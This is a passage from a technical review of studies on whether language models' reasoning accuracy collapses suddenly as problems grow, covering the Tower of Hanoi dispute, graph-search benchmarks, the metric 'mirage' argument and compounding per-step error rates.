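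The most important error was about the output limit. In the first version, Lawsen assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, so the total would grow with the square of the number of moves. A model would then reach the 64,000-token limit at 6 or 7 discs, close to where accuracy collapsed. Readers pointed out that models don't work this way on large puzzles. In the revised version, Lawsen put the limit at 12 or 13 discs and conceded that the collapse "occurs well before these theoretical limits". He kept the claim that models choose to stop early, citing one that broke off its list "to avoid making this too long".

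### Which objections survive

Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in an appendix and removed some of the disputed puzzles. Lawsen's comment was partly right and partly wrong, so each puzzle is worth considering separately.

The output limit is a valid objection to the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 discs, and the Apple team dropped those results. It does not explain the collapse at 7 or 8 discs, because even an eight-disc solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. The team also found that the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten discs, and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. This also counts against the idea that the models merely stopped early, because their lists contained illegal moves, whereas a list that is only cut short can be correct up to that point.

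The models' success at writing computer programs shows that they knew the method. But the same few lines of code solve the puzzle for 3 discs or for 15, so adding discs no longer makes the task harder, and there is no drop in accuracy to explain. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself.

They also observed that models sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with ten, which they saw as inconsistent because a model that has mastered the method should get equally far in both. Yet chance alone could produce such cases. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of getting each move wrong, it will make a mistake within the first 50 moves in 39 per cent of runs and get past move 100 in 37 per cent. So the Tower of Hanoi results show a real failure to write out long solutions reliably, but they are weak evidence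 of a critical point. The team also did not compare the models with people, as VentureBeat pointed out, and many people would presumably make a mistake somewhere in the 255 moves that eight discs require.

The objection that some river-crossing puzzles have no solution is correct for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles, although they described the problem as a shift in the puzzle's dynamics and did not explicitly call them unsolvable. Their reply that accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs is also correct. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and the first error came as early as move 4. But the only smaller puzzle has two pairs, so the results cannot show whether accuracy would drop suddenly or gradually on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few river-crossing puzzles with more than two pairs in training.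 Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all five-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, so the number of moves cannot explain its failure on the three-pair river crossing.

The checker-jumping results hold up best in the dispute, because none of Lawsen's main objections explains the failures. Every size of the puzzle has a solution, and the 24 moves needed for four checkers of each colour fit easily within the output limit.

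In Blocks World, the mismatch between the prompt and the marking may have made the models' task harder than intended, and the Apple team's reply does not address it. The drop also looks less sudden than in the other puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 solved only 44.1 per cent of the four-block puzzles, yet the team places its collapse at 30 blocks.

The Apple team also tested whether random sampling caused the failures, since a model that picks its next token partly by chance will occasionally pick a bad one. They ran R1 at temperature zero, which removes this randomness, and it failed at eight discs, slightly earlier than with sampling. Random sampling was therefore not the main cause. But the test is weak evidence of how sharp the drop is, because a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer to the same puzzle every time. Any decline will then look abrupt, as it does with a single attempt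 per level.

### A search task with shorter answers

In October 2025, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues introduced a test called the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD) in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*. They cited Lawsen's comment as a reason to doubt the Apple results and chose a task in which the work does not grow exponentially. The model receives a list of one-way links between numbered points and must find a path from a start to a goal.

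Their small example has five links: 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3. The task is to get from 5 to 6. From 5, the solver can go to 4 or 3. Neither is the goal, so the solver has to look two steps ahead to see that 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads only to 1. This problem therefore has two branches and a "lookahead" of 2.

Lookahead is the number of rounds of search needed to determine the right first step, if each round extends every branch by one link. It can be much smaller than the length of the path, so a problem doesn't count as hard merely because its answer is long. Suppose the goal were at the end of a longer route, 5→3→6→7→8, and point 4 led nowhere. The path would have four links, but the lookahead would still be 2, because after two rounds only the branch through 3 continues.

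A weakness of NLGraph, an older test, is that its hard problems use graphs with many points but need very little search. Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated that the average lookahead on these problems was at most about 1.8. On the same problems, o3-mini scored 99 per cent and R1 scored 96.

DeepRD has ten problems for each combination of branch count (2, 4, 8 or 16) and lookahead (from 2 to 800). The models tested were R1, V3, o3-mini and GPT-4o, with a few runs of the full o3. These too date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

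When the models had to give the full path, accuracy dropped abruptly and ended at zero. The reasoning models stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than the ordinary ones, but their accuracy dropped at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, or earlier if there were many branches. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 solved 10 per cent of problems with two branches and none with more branches. R1 and o3-mini rarely ran out of tokens, and they tended to write less as lookahead increased, as the Apple team had also found. These answers are short compared with a large Tower of Hanoi solution, so a tendency to avoid writing out thousands of moves is a less convincing explanation here.

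Ten problems per combination is enough to distinguish success from failure but not to trace the shape of the drop. If a model's true success rate is 50 per cent, it could easily score anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent on ten problems. Longer lookaheads also make the lists longer, because each branch has to be about as long as the lookahead. A problem with 16 branches and a lookahead of 100 has at least 1,600 points, compared with about 200 for two branches. Accuracy may therefore drop earlier with more branches partly because the model has more to read.

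### One step instead of a whole path

Rameshkumar and colleagues also turned each graph into a deduction problem. Every point became a made-up property, and every link became a rule such as "If someone is appddi, then they are moeodf". They told the model that a person had one property and asked it for the next step in a proof that the person had another, so it no longer had to write the whole path.

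When the models only had to give the first step of the path, their accuracy dropped earlier, at a lookahead of about 16 to 32 for the reasoning models, even though a mistake late in the path could no longer make the answer wrong. This is probably because choosing the right first step requires as much search as finding the whole path.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring, because the English rules are also longer and harder to search than a list of number pairs. But when the researchers scored only the first step on the original number graphs, accuracy still generally declined as lookahead increased.

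Scoring a single step makes it easier to be right by chance. Guessing is correct 50 per cent of the time with two branches and 25 per cent with four, and the models' accuracy levelled off near these values. GPT-4o appeared to do best on the hardest problems, but it wrote fewer than ten tokens on average and was probably guessing.

To see how much this matters in practice, Rameshkumar and colleagues examined real graphs and proofs. In both a large knowledge graph and a pool of 24 other graph datasets, 99% of problems had a lookahead of 100 or less, so problems beyond the models' range were rare. Mathematical proofs came much closer to the limit, with a median length of about 16 lines in one collection, although a line of proof corresponds only roughly to a step of lookahead.

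### Why the order of the facts matters

The simplest DeepRD problems are chains, in which each point leads to exactly one other, so the solver only has to follow the links to the end. The models did much better on chains than on graphs with two branches, but their accuracy still dropped on long chains. The longest had a depth of 1,536.

But when the researchers listed the links in the order of the path, all the models were nearly perfect. The answers were just as long as before, so neither the token limit nor the number of steps can explain the failures on shuffled chains. Shuffling the list means the model has to find the next link among all the others at every step, instead of reading it right after the last one. Many of the failures must therefore come from looking up facts.

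R1's written reasoning supports this. The researchers read 20 cases with a lookahead of at least 300 in which R1 wrongly reported that there was no path. In 15, it had overlooked a link in the middle of the search, and in five it had missed one of the branches at the start. In one case it wrote that a link was "not listed" when it was. After such a slip, R1 usually continued correctly along the wrong branch until it reached a dead end. A single oversight was enough to produce the wrong answer, without a general breakdown in its reasoning.

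Rameshkumar and colleagues regard the drops as a limit on reasoning related to the complexity of the training data. The ordering result suggests a more specific explanation, that links may be harder to find in a longer list. Longer problems would then have both more steps and a greater risk of error at each step. Suppose each link takes one step, and the risk of error per step is 0.1 per cent with 100 links and grows in proportion to the length of the list. Accuracy will then be 90 per cent at 100 links, 67 at 200, 20 at 400 and almost zero at 800. If the risk stayed at 0.1 per cent, accuracy at 800 links would still be 45 per cent. Accuracy can therefore drop steeply even if lookup worsens steadily and doesn't change suddenly at any particular length.

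### How later models have done

Later models have done much better on some of the same puzzles, though researchers have mostly changed the test too. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini alone solved 73 per cent of a set of Tower of Hanoi puzzles of increasing length, and 91 per cent with a planning system. The paper presents this as refuting earlier claims that language models cannot get beyond six discs.

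However, models still fail at the Tower of Hanoi in some tests, including those by Utsho and colleagues. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also found a collapse on ten-disc puzzles with scrambled labels, and attributed it to small random errors that accumulate.

The clearest progress is in checker jumping, where the Apple team had reported that accuracy collapsed at four checkers of each colour. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on boards with 13 to 17 checkers of each colour, which take 195 to 323 moves. It supplied the winning strategy and split the task into separate requests, which is easier than writing out the whole solution in one response. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs that succeeded.

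| Method | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request per move | 0 | 36 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| One request per move, with repeated votes | 20 | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| LEAD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

In the simplest method, GPT-5.2 sees only the current board and gives the next move. With voting, it answers repeatedly until one move is three votes ahead. LEAD first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they don't, the model plans eight moves ahead from the current board and from the one before it, and LEAD chooses the move by a vote across these plans.

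The middle row is hard to reconcile with a critical size. GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15, almost all with 16 and none with 17. Pushkin and Abbé explain this by a few hard positions in which the model gives the wrong move more than half the time. Majority voting then selects the wrong move, and one such position is enough to make the whole solution fail. On most other moves the model almost never makes a mistake. A larger board can therefore be easier than a smaller one if its solution avoids these hard positions.

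The Apple team would have seen a collapse if they had tested GPT-5.2 with this voting method on boards of 14 and 15 and stopped there. Different models also struggled with largely different positions, so how hard a position is seems to depend more on the model than on the puzzle.

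## The case that sharp changes come from the choice of metric

The mirage argument began as a claim about model size, where it is easier to follow than for harder logic problems. Wei and colleagues had stressed that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford University replied in 2023 that, in many cases, the scoring method had made these abilities seem to appear suddenly and unpredictably. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS.

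### From smooth loss to sudden success

Training adjusts a language model to reduce its cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so a probability of 0.9 means a loss of 0.105. Averaged over large amounts of text, the loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power of the number of parameters *N*:

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \quad \alpha < 0$$

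Here *c* and *α* are constants, and the argument doesn't depend on this exact form. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability *p* of getting one token right, which climbs smoothly towards 1:

$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

Exact-match accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is then about $p^L$, while the expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. The table compares the two for *L* = 10. The model-size column sets the smallest model's size to 1 and assumes that the loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters (*α* = −0.5).

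| Probability of a right token, *p* | Loss per token | Relative model size | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 4.5 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 19 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 493 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The last two columns describe the same four models. By exact match, they go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, while the number of wrong tokens halves from the first model to the second, halves again at the third, and falls to a fifth of that at the fourth.

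A longer answer moves the exact-match curve to the right without making it steeper on the logarithmic axis that researchers normally use for model size. Whatever the value of *L*, accuracy rises from 10 to 90 per cent over the same multiple of model size, about 480 when *α* = −0.5. Accuracy on short answers seems to rise less suddenly because even small models get many of them right, so the steep part of the curve lies below the range tested. The curve never sharpens into a step, so the formula describes a crossover.

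The wide gaps in size between GPT-3 models make the rise look more abrupt. The largest model is 26 times the size of the second largest. With the same *α*, exact match could rise from 20 to 73 per cent between those two models, with no model of intermediate size to show that the rise was smooth.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation treats the error rate as the same for every token, which they call "empirically false", and that one of their approximations is not mathematically rigorous. The step from average loss to a particular task is a bigger worry. Arithmetic makes up a tiny part of ordinary text, so a model could learn to add quite suddenly while its average loss hardly changed. Whether *p* rises smoothly on a given task therefore has to be tested.

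### Arithmetic, benchmarks and images

The first test had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump as model size increased. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to reach the right answer, and reported smooth improvement with size.

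They also generated more test problems, because a test of 100 problems cannot measure an accuracy below 1 per cent. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will score zero on about 90 per cent of such tests, but it should get about ten right on a test of 10,000 problems. With the larger test sets, every model scored above chance, so some of the apparent zeros had been very low accuracies. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts.

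For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergent abilities. In a separate list that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and ordinary multiple-choice marking. When the team switched from multiple-choice marking to the Brier score on tasks where LaMDA, a family of Google models, had seemed to improve suddenly, the jumps disappeared.

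The 92 per cent figure would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench results used those two metrics anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways. They also warn that some jumps would appear by chance among so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number of combinations at about a million, although the figures they give (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000.

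In the third test, the researchers created jumps on purpose. The average error of small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs fell steadily as the networks got larger. When the researchers instead counted only the images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified every character in a set correctly. This proves that the choice of metric can produce a jump, but not that the jumps in language models arose that way. The evidence for that claim comes from the two arithmetic tasks and a handful of tasks from BIG-Bench.

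The paper's conclusion is that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and others may be real. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), saying that the mirage exists only "because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence supports the paper's conclusion better than his stronger claim.

### How well the tests hold up

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that the GPT-3 curves under edit distance are not especially smooth. The graph showing that small models score above chance has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent look gentle.

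These are fair criticisms of the claim that the jump had vanished. Larger test sets show that small models score above zero, but the later improvement is just as large. The objection to edit distance is weaker, because a model that gets three of four digits right has done more of the calculation correctly than one that gets none right. The size of the numerical error mostly depends on which digit is wrong.

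Berti and colleagues also dispute the BIG-Bench analysis, which used an "emergence score" that divides the gap between the best and worst results by a typical difference between neighbouring model sizes. By their account, a case had to score above 100 to count. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get only 8.5, although many people would call the last step a jump. The cut-off does look strict, but the 92 per cent figure comes from Wei's list and does not depend on the cut-off. The jump in the example is also less clear than it seems, because with ten-token answers the four scores correspond to *p* values of about 0.74, 0.79, 0.85 and 0.99, which rise unevenly but much less sharply.

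Their most direct counter-evidence is a group of tasks on which Wei and colleagues had found that scores jump even with partial credit. These include an arithmetic task, questions about chemical elements, phonetic transcription and translation from French to English. The translation result is doubtful because it used BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. BLEU multiplies the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so having no four-word matches gives a score of zero. Schaeffer and colleagues had already classed BLEU as a sharp metric, and in their simulations it fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 per cent. A metric that gives partial credit can therefore still contain an all-or-nothing rule, and the metrics used for the other tasks need the same check.

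### A threshold in the training loss

The best-developed reply is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which plots performance against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, instead of model size. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, testing them repeatedly during training, and also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

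On eight of the twelve test sets, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, it was no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in English, C-Eval, which has similar questions in Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems.

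The threshold on MMLU and C-Eval remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option. It also remained under the Brier score, if that score is read carefully. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75. Neither model's probabilities depend on the question, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 only means that the model has become less overconfident. The score dropped below 0.75 only once the loss had passed the threshold.

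This casts doubt on the LaMDA test. Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer's team divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks shown, and only the largest model did better than that. The smooth curves would then mostly show small models guessing less confidently, and real knowledge would still appear only at the largest size.

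Du and colleagues did find a threshold, but accuracy on MMLU doesn't jump there. It stays near the 25 per cent expected from guessing and then rises gradually. In their formula, accuracy corrected for guessing is exactly zero above a critical loss and rises below it. The curve would then have a corner at the critical loss, and a lack of smoothness is one of the marks of a phase transition. But the measurements aren't precise enough to distinguish a corner from a smooth curve that stays very close to chance for a while. Even with MMLU's 14,042 questions, the sampling error at an accuracy near 25 per cent is about 0.4 percentage points, so smaller gains would be hard to see.

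The continuous metrics also covered only the two sets of exam questions. The results on GSM8K, which is closer to multi-step deduction, rely on exact match, so the threshold there could still come from the choice of metric.

### What the mirage side has found since

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) returned to multiple-choice questions in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They followed the calculation from the model's raw probabilities to the final mark, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90 per cent of them. When they compared the right answer with the other options, only about 40 per cent of questions showed such a correlation. Turning the comparison into a right-or-wrong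 mark weakened the correlation further.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions depends partly on how a model distributes probability among the wrong options. A model that gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if it spreads the rest evenly, but incorrectly if it puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong option. As models improve, wrong options often gain probability along with the right one, presumably because the models are learning what plausible answers look like.

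In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to remove apparent jumps in multiple-choice results, but they later found that it did little to restore predictability. They also acknowledged Du's finding that emergence persists on many tasks under continuous metrics. Both camps accept that the probability of the right answer can rise smoothly while a model's ability to tell it from wrong answers, which is what matters in a reasoning test, does not improve smoothly.

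In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (September 2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues make a stronger case that performance improves smoothly on open-ended problems. They tested the Pythia models, an older public family with up to 12 billion parameters, on GSM8K and competition mathematics. They measured the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, with *k* as high as 10,000. Smooth formulas fitted the results reasonably well across five orders of magnitude of training computation. Forecasts for the model trained with the most computation were reliable when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of its training computation.

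Du and colleagues ruled out Pythia for studying emergence because even its largest model did no better than chance on GSM8K. Given enough attempts, however, Pythia models show gradual progress on it. This repeats the earlier point about small test sets and weakens the case for a threshold on GSM8K. Some of the progress may be luck, because the answers to school mathematics problems are often small whole numbers, and thousands of attempts will produce some of them by chance.

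A smooth curve can also fit existing models well but predict later ones badly. For single attempts, the fitted formula includes a permanent error term of about 2, which caps accuracy on GSM8K near 14 per cent however much computation goes into training. Berti and colleagues cite a score of 96.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model had different data and much more training of other kinds, so its score doesn't refute the formula for Pythia.

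### Abrupt changes without a pass mark

Some sharp changes appear even in measures that have no pass mark, so scoring cannot explain all of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. One of their examples concerns induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of a sequence and predict that it will continue the same way, so that after "A B C A B" they favour C.

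In models that Olsson and colleagues studied, these components formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The researchers measured how much a model gains from extra context by subtracting its loss on the 50th token of a text from its loss on the 500th. This measure is continuous, yet it changed abruptly in the same period, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. An average loss that looks smooth can thus hide a sudden improvement in one skill, which the original derivation does not account for.

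Berti and colleagues describe a similar result across model sizes. Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and web text, and found sharp transitions in how well the models learned the biographies, even when measuring loss instead of accuracy. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a model's writing during training, including word length and vocabulary.

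A sharp change in a continuous measure may still have gradual causes. Barez and colleagues discuss small networks learning modular arithmetic, the kind used for clock times. The networks' loss on new problems stays high for a long time and then drops sharply, but the internal mechanism for solving the problems develops gradually while the loss is still high. Scoring does not create this drop, but the drop is more sudden than any change inside the network.

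Some evidence also suggests that performance changes smoothly even when measured by ordinary accuracy. Sun and Wang, whose study Berti and colleagues also review, analysed leaderboard results for two groups of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. However, pooling so many models would hide jumps that occur at different sizes in different families, so this result is weak evidence about any one family.

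### One model and longer deductions

Almost all of this evidence concerns models that are made larger or trained further. Some parts of the mirage argument apply better than others to a fixed model tested on harder problems.

Small test sets can also make low accuracy look like zero. A model that solves 5 per cent of very hard problems will score zero on 60 per cent of ten-problem tests, and on 28 per cent of tests with 25 attempts. A model reported to collapse "to zero" in tests of that size may therefore still be able to solve some of the problems.

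Multiple-choice marking could also produce a collapse in a fixed model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general mechanism, in which a model has a continuous hidden score and the benchmark records only whether that score exceeds a threshold. On a true/false question, the hidden score could be the margin by which the model favours the right answer. Suppose this margin follows a bell curve across problems, with a standard deviation of 1, and its average falls in equal steps from 3 to 2, 1 and 0 as problems get harder. Accuracy will then be 99.9, 98, 84 and 50 per cent. If the average stays at zero on still harder problems, because the model cannot tell the right answer from the wrong one, accuracy stays at 50 per cent.

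A linear decline in the margin therefore appears in accuracy as a plateau, a sharp drop and a flat floor, much like the curves that Zhang and colleagues reported for logical deduction. If this explanation is right, the margin should already be shrinking on the easier problems, where accuracy is still high. Zhang and colleagues recorded only one answer per problem, at temperature zero, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the margin was shrinking.

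Under exact match, however, $p^L$ falls fastest at the start and has no plateau if *p* stays the same as the answer gets longer. Under partial credit, a model with a constant *p* of 0.95 should get about 95 per cent of the steps right whether a proof has five steps or forty, provided that each step is judged from a correct starting point. A fall in that percentage would mean that *p* itself had dropped, and changing the metric would not remove the fall.

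The mirage argument doesn't explain why *p* should drop. For model size, it could rely on the well-established finding that loss falls smoothly as models grow. No comparable law describes how a fixed model's reliability at each step changes as a deduction gets longer or more complex, so that reliability could decline steadily or stay level and then drop sharply.

The graph-search experiments described earlier suggest that something like this does happen. Accuracy still fell on deeper searches when the models had to give only the first step, so all-or-nothing marking of a long answer cannot explain that drop.

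## The case that small errors add up without any transition

The third position is that accuracy falls because a long problem gives a model many chances to make a small mistake, and these chances add up. If so, a smooth formula should relate accuracy to problem length, and a drop that scoring cannot explain could still occur without a critical point.

Researchers have proposed two formulas for how small errors add up. The simpler one assumes the same chance of error at every step and gives no plateau in accuracy on short problems. The other adds a mechanism that keeps small errors harmless until they grow too large, which produces a plateau followed by a steep fall.

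### A constant chance of error

Let *p* be the step accuracy, the probability that a model carries out one step correctly given a correct state before it. If *p* is the same at every step and any mistake ruins the answer, the chance of an error-free run of *N* steps is $p^N$. The horizon length is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen level *s*:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

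For *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, this is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy, *p* | Steps at 80 per cent success | Steps at 50 per cent | Steps at 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 69 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 223 | 693 | 2,301 |
| 0.9999 | 2,231 | 6,931 | 23,025 |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors has a horizon ten times as long. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely show on a test of single steps, but it moves the horizon from 69 steps to 693. At either accuracy, success falls from 80 to 10 per cent over about a tenfold increase in length. Since better models fail at greater lengths but no more suddenly in proportion to length, the formula describes a crossover by the definition used here.

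Applying a threshold can make this smooth curve look like a sudden drop. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, assumes that a model's "decision advantage" (the probability that the right conclusion is true minus the probability that it is false, given the model's internal state) shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Liao then chooses a reliability threshold and calls the length at which the advantage crosses it the critical length. If the advantage starts at 1 and loses 1 per cent per step, the critical length is 69 steps for a threshold of 0.5 and 229 for a threshold of 0.1, although the rate of loss doesn't change at either length.

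### Running totals and a model's own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how long models can carry out a trivial procedure. Each model got a list of common five-letter words, each paired with an integer from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

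Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out their working. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of having made no errors. At a constant step accuracy of 0.99, its chance would not have fallen that low until turn 69. The researchers also scored each update separately, against the total the model had last reported, and found that accuracy per turn fell as the run went on.

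They considered two causes, the growing length of the conversation and the model's own earlier mistakes, and separated them by rewriting the conversation history. When every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, even for the very large models. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a series of errors with more errors. Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

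However, self-conditioning cannot make the chance of an error-free run fall faster, because it begins only after the first mistake, when the run has already failed. Qwen3 32B's early decline must therefore have another cause, such as the longer conversation. Self-conditioning matters more when scoring gives partial credit, or in tasks where a model could detect and correct a mistake.

Sinha and colleagues also gave reasoning models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models date from 2025, and the comparison between them is now more useful than the numbers themselves. If step accuracy were constant, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,940. Their step accuracies would differ by only 0.04 percentage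 points, yet GPT-5 managed five times as many steps. These results illustrate the formula but don't test it, because the researchers measured only one point on each model's curve.

### How well the constant-error law fits

Testing the law properly requires measuring accuracy at many problem lengths. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 6,000 trials on five models for *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, using problems of 5 to 50 steps in three domains. In the spatial domain, a model tracks a 3 × 3 grid of numbers through rotations and shifts. In the symbolic domain, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the relational domain, which is the closest of the three to logical deduction, it tracks alliances and rivalries among ten agents, and each new relationship implies others.

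The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which are now old. They tested none of the specialised reasoning models of the time. They fitted one value of *p* for each model in each domain and reported that the formula fits "without exception" in all three domains. The table shows some of the measured accuracies, with the values that the fitted *p* gives in brackets, all as percentages.

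| Model and domain | Fitted *p* | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, symbolic | 0.987 | 97.5 (94) | 90 (88) | 85 (82) | 57.5 (68) | 55 (52) |
| Claude, spatial | 0.929 | 57.5 (69) | 25 (48) | 15 (33) | 10 (11) | 10 (3) |
| DeepSeek, symbolic | 0.955 | 37.5 (79) | 30 (63) | 45 (50) | 35 (25) | 12.5 (10) |
| Claude, relational | 0.863 | 35 (48) | 5 (23) | 0 (11) | 7.5 (1) | 5 (0) |

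Each measured figure comes from about 40 trials, so it could easily be off by 10 to 16 points. Claude's symbolic results are well within that margin of the law's predictions, and they decline steadily with no sudden drop. Its relational results fit the law less well. The gap at 5 steps could be chance, but at 10 and 15 steps the law overestimates Claude's accuracy by too much for chance to explain. From 25 steps onwards the law underestimates accuracy, predicting about two correct answers in 240 trials when Claude gave nine.

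Lucky answers may explain much of this. Chapra and colleagues compared each model's written steps with the correct ones and found that 14.5 per cent of all correct answers followed wrong steps. For Claude in the relational domain, the figure was 56 per cent (14 of 25). If the nine late successes were among those 14, they have distorted the fit, since even one correct answer at 50 steps is very unlikely unless *p* is high. Refitting with those nine marked wrong gives a *p* of about 0.76. The law then predicts 26 per cent at 5 steps and 7 per cent at 10, which is compatible with the measurements, and the horizon shrinks from 4.7 steps to 2.6. The relational results therefore don't rule out a constant step accuracy, but they are a weak test of it, because almost all of Claude's credible successes come from a single length.

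DeepSeek's symbolic results are harder to reconcile with the law. The model solved 37.5 per cent of five-step problems, half of what its fitted *p* predicts, and 52.5 per cent of 20-step problems. Something unrelated to length apparently spoiled more than half of its runs. The claim that the law fits everywhere is therefore wrong for symbolic problems as well as relational ones.

Chapra and colleagues argue that true accuracy should fall faster than $p^N$ because one error makes later errors more likely. But under $p^N$ a run already fails at its first error, so later errors cannot lower accuracy further. For a given number of errors, accuracy is higher when they cluster in the same runs. If a model makes 100 errors in 100 ten-step runs, independent errors spoil about 65 runs, while errors that fill whole runs spoil only ten. If accuracy falls faster than $p^N$, the more likely reason is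 that the model becomes less accurate at each step even when its earlier steps are correct.

They also report that prompting doesn't raise the relational ceiling. Claude solved none of 20 problems with 15 steps, even when the prompt made it restate every relationship after each step. However, a prompt that gave each agent a labelled slot raised accuracy to 20 per cent, so how the model records the state does matter.

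### Uneven steps and uneven tasks

The multiplication rule has some independent support. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested whether models stay consistent across ten linked questions when they assess clinical trials for bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro was consistent on 98.9 per cent of individual questions. Under the rule, it should be fully consistent on 89.4 per cent of trials, and the measured figure was 89.0. For two weaker models, the predictions were 11.9 and 2.2 per cent, and the results were 8.8 and zero. These predictions may be too high because some questions are harder than others, and unequal accuracies have a smaller product than equal ones with the same average. Every trial had ten questions, so the results support multiplying the accuracies but don't show how accuracy changes with the number of questions.

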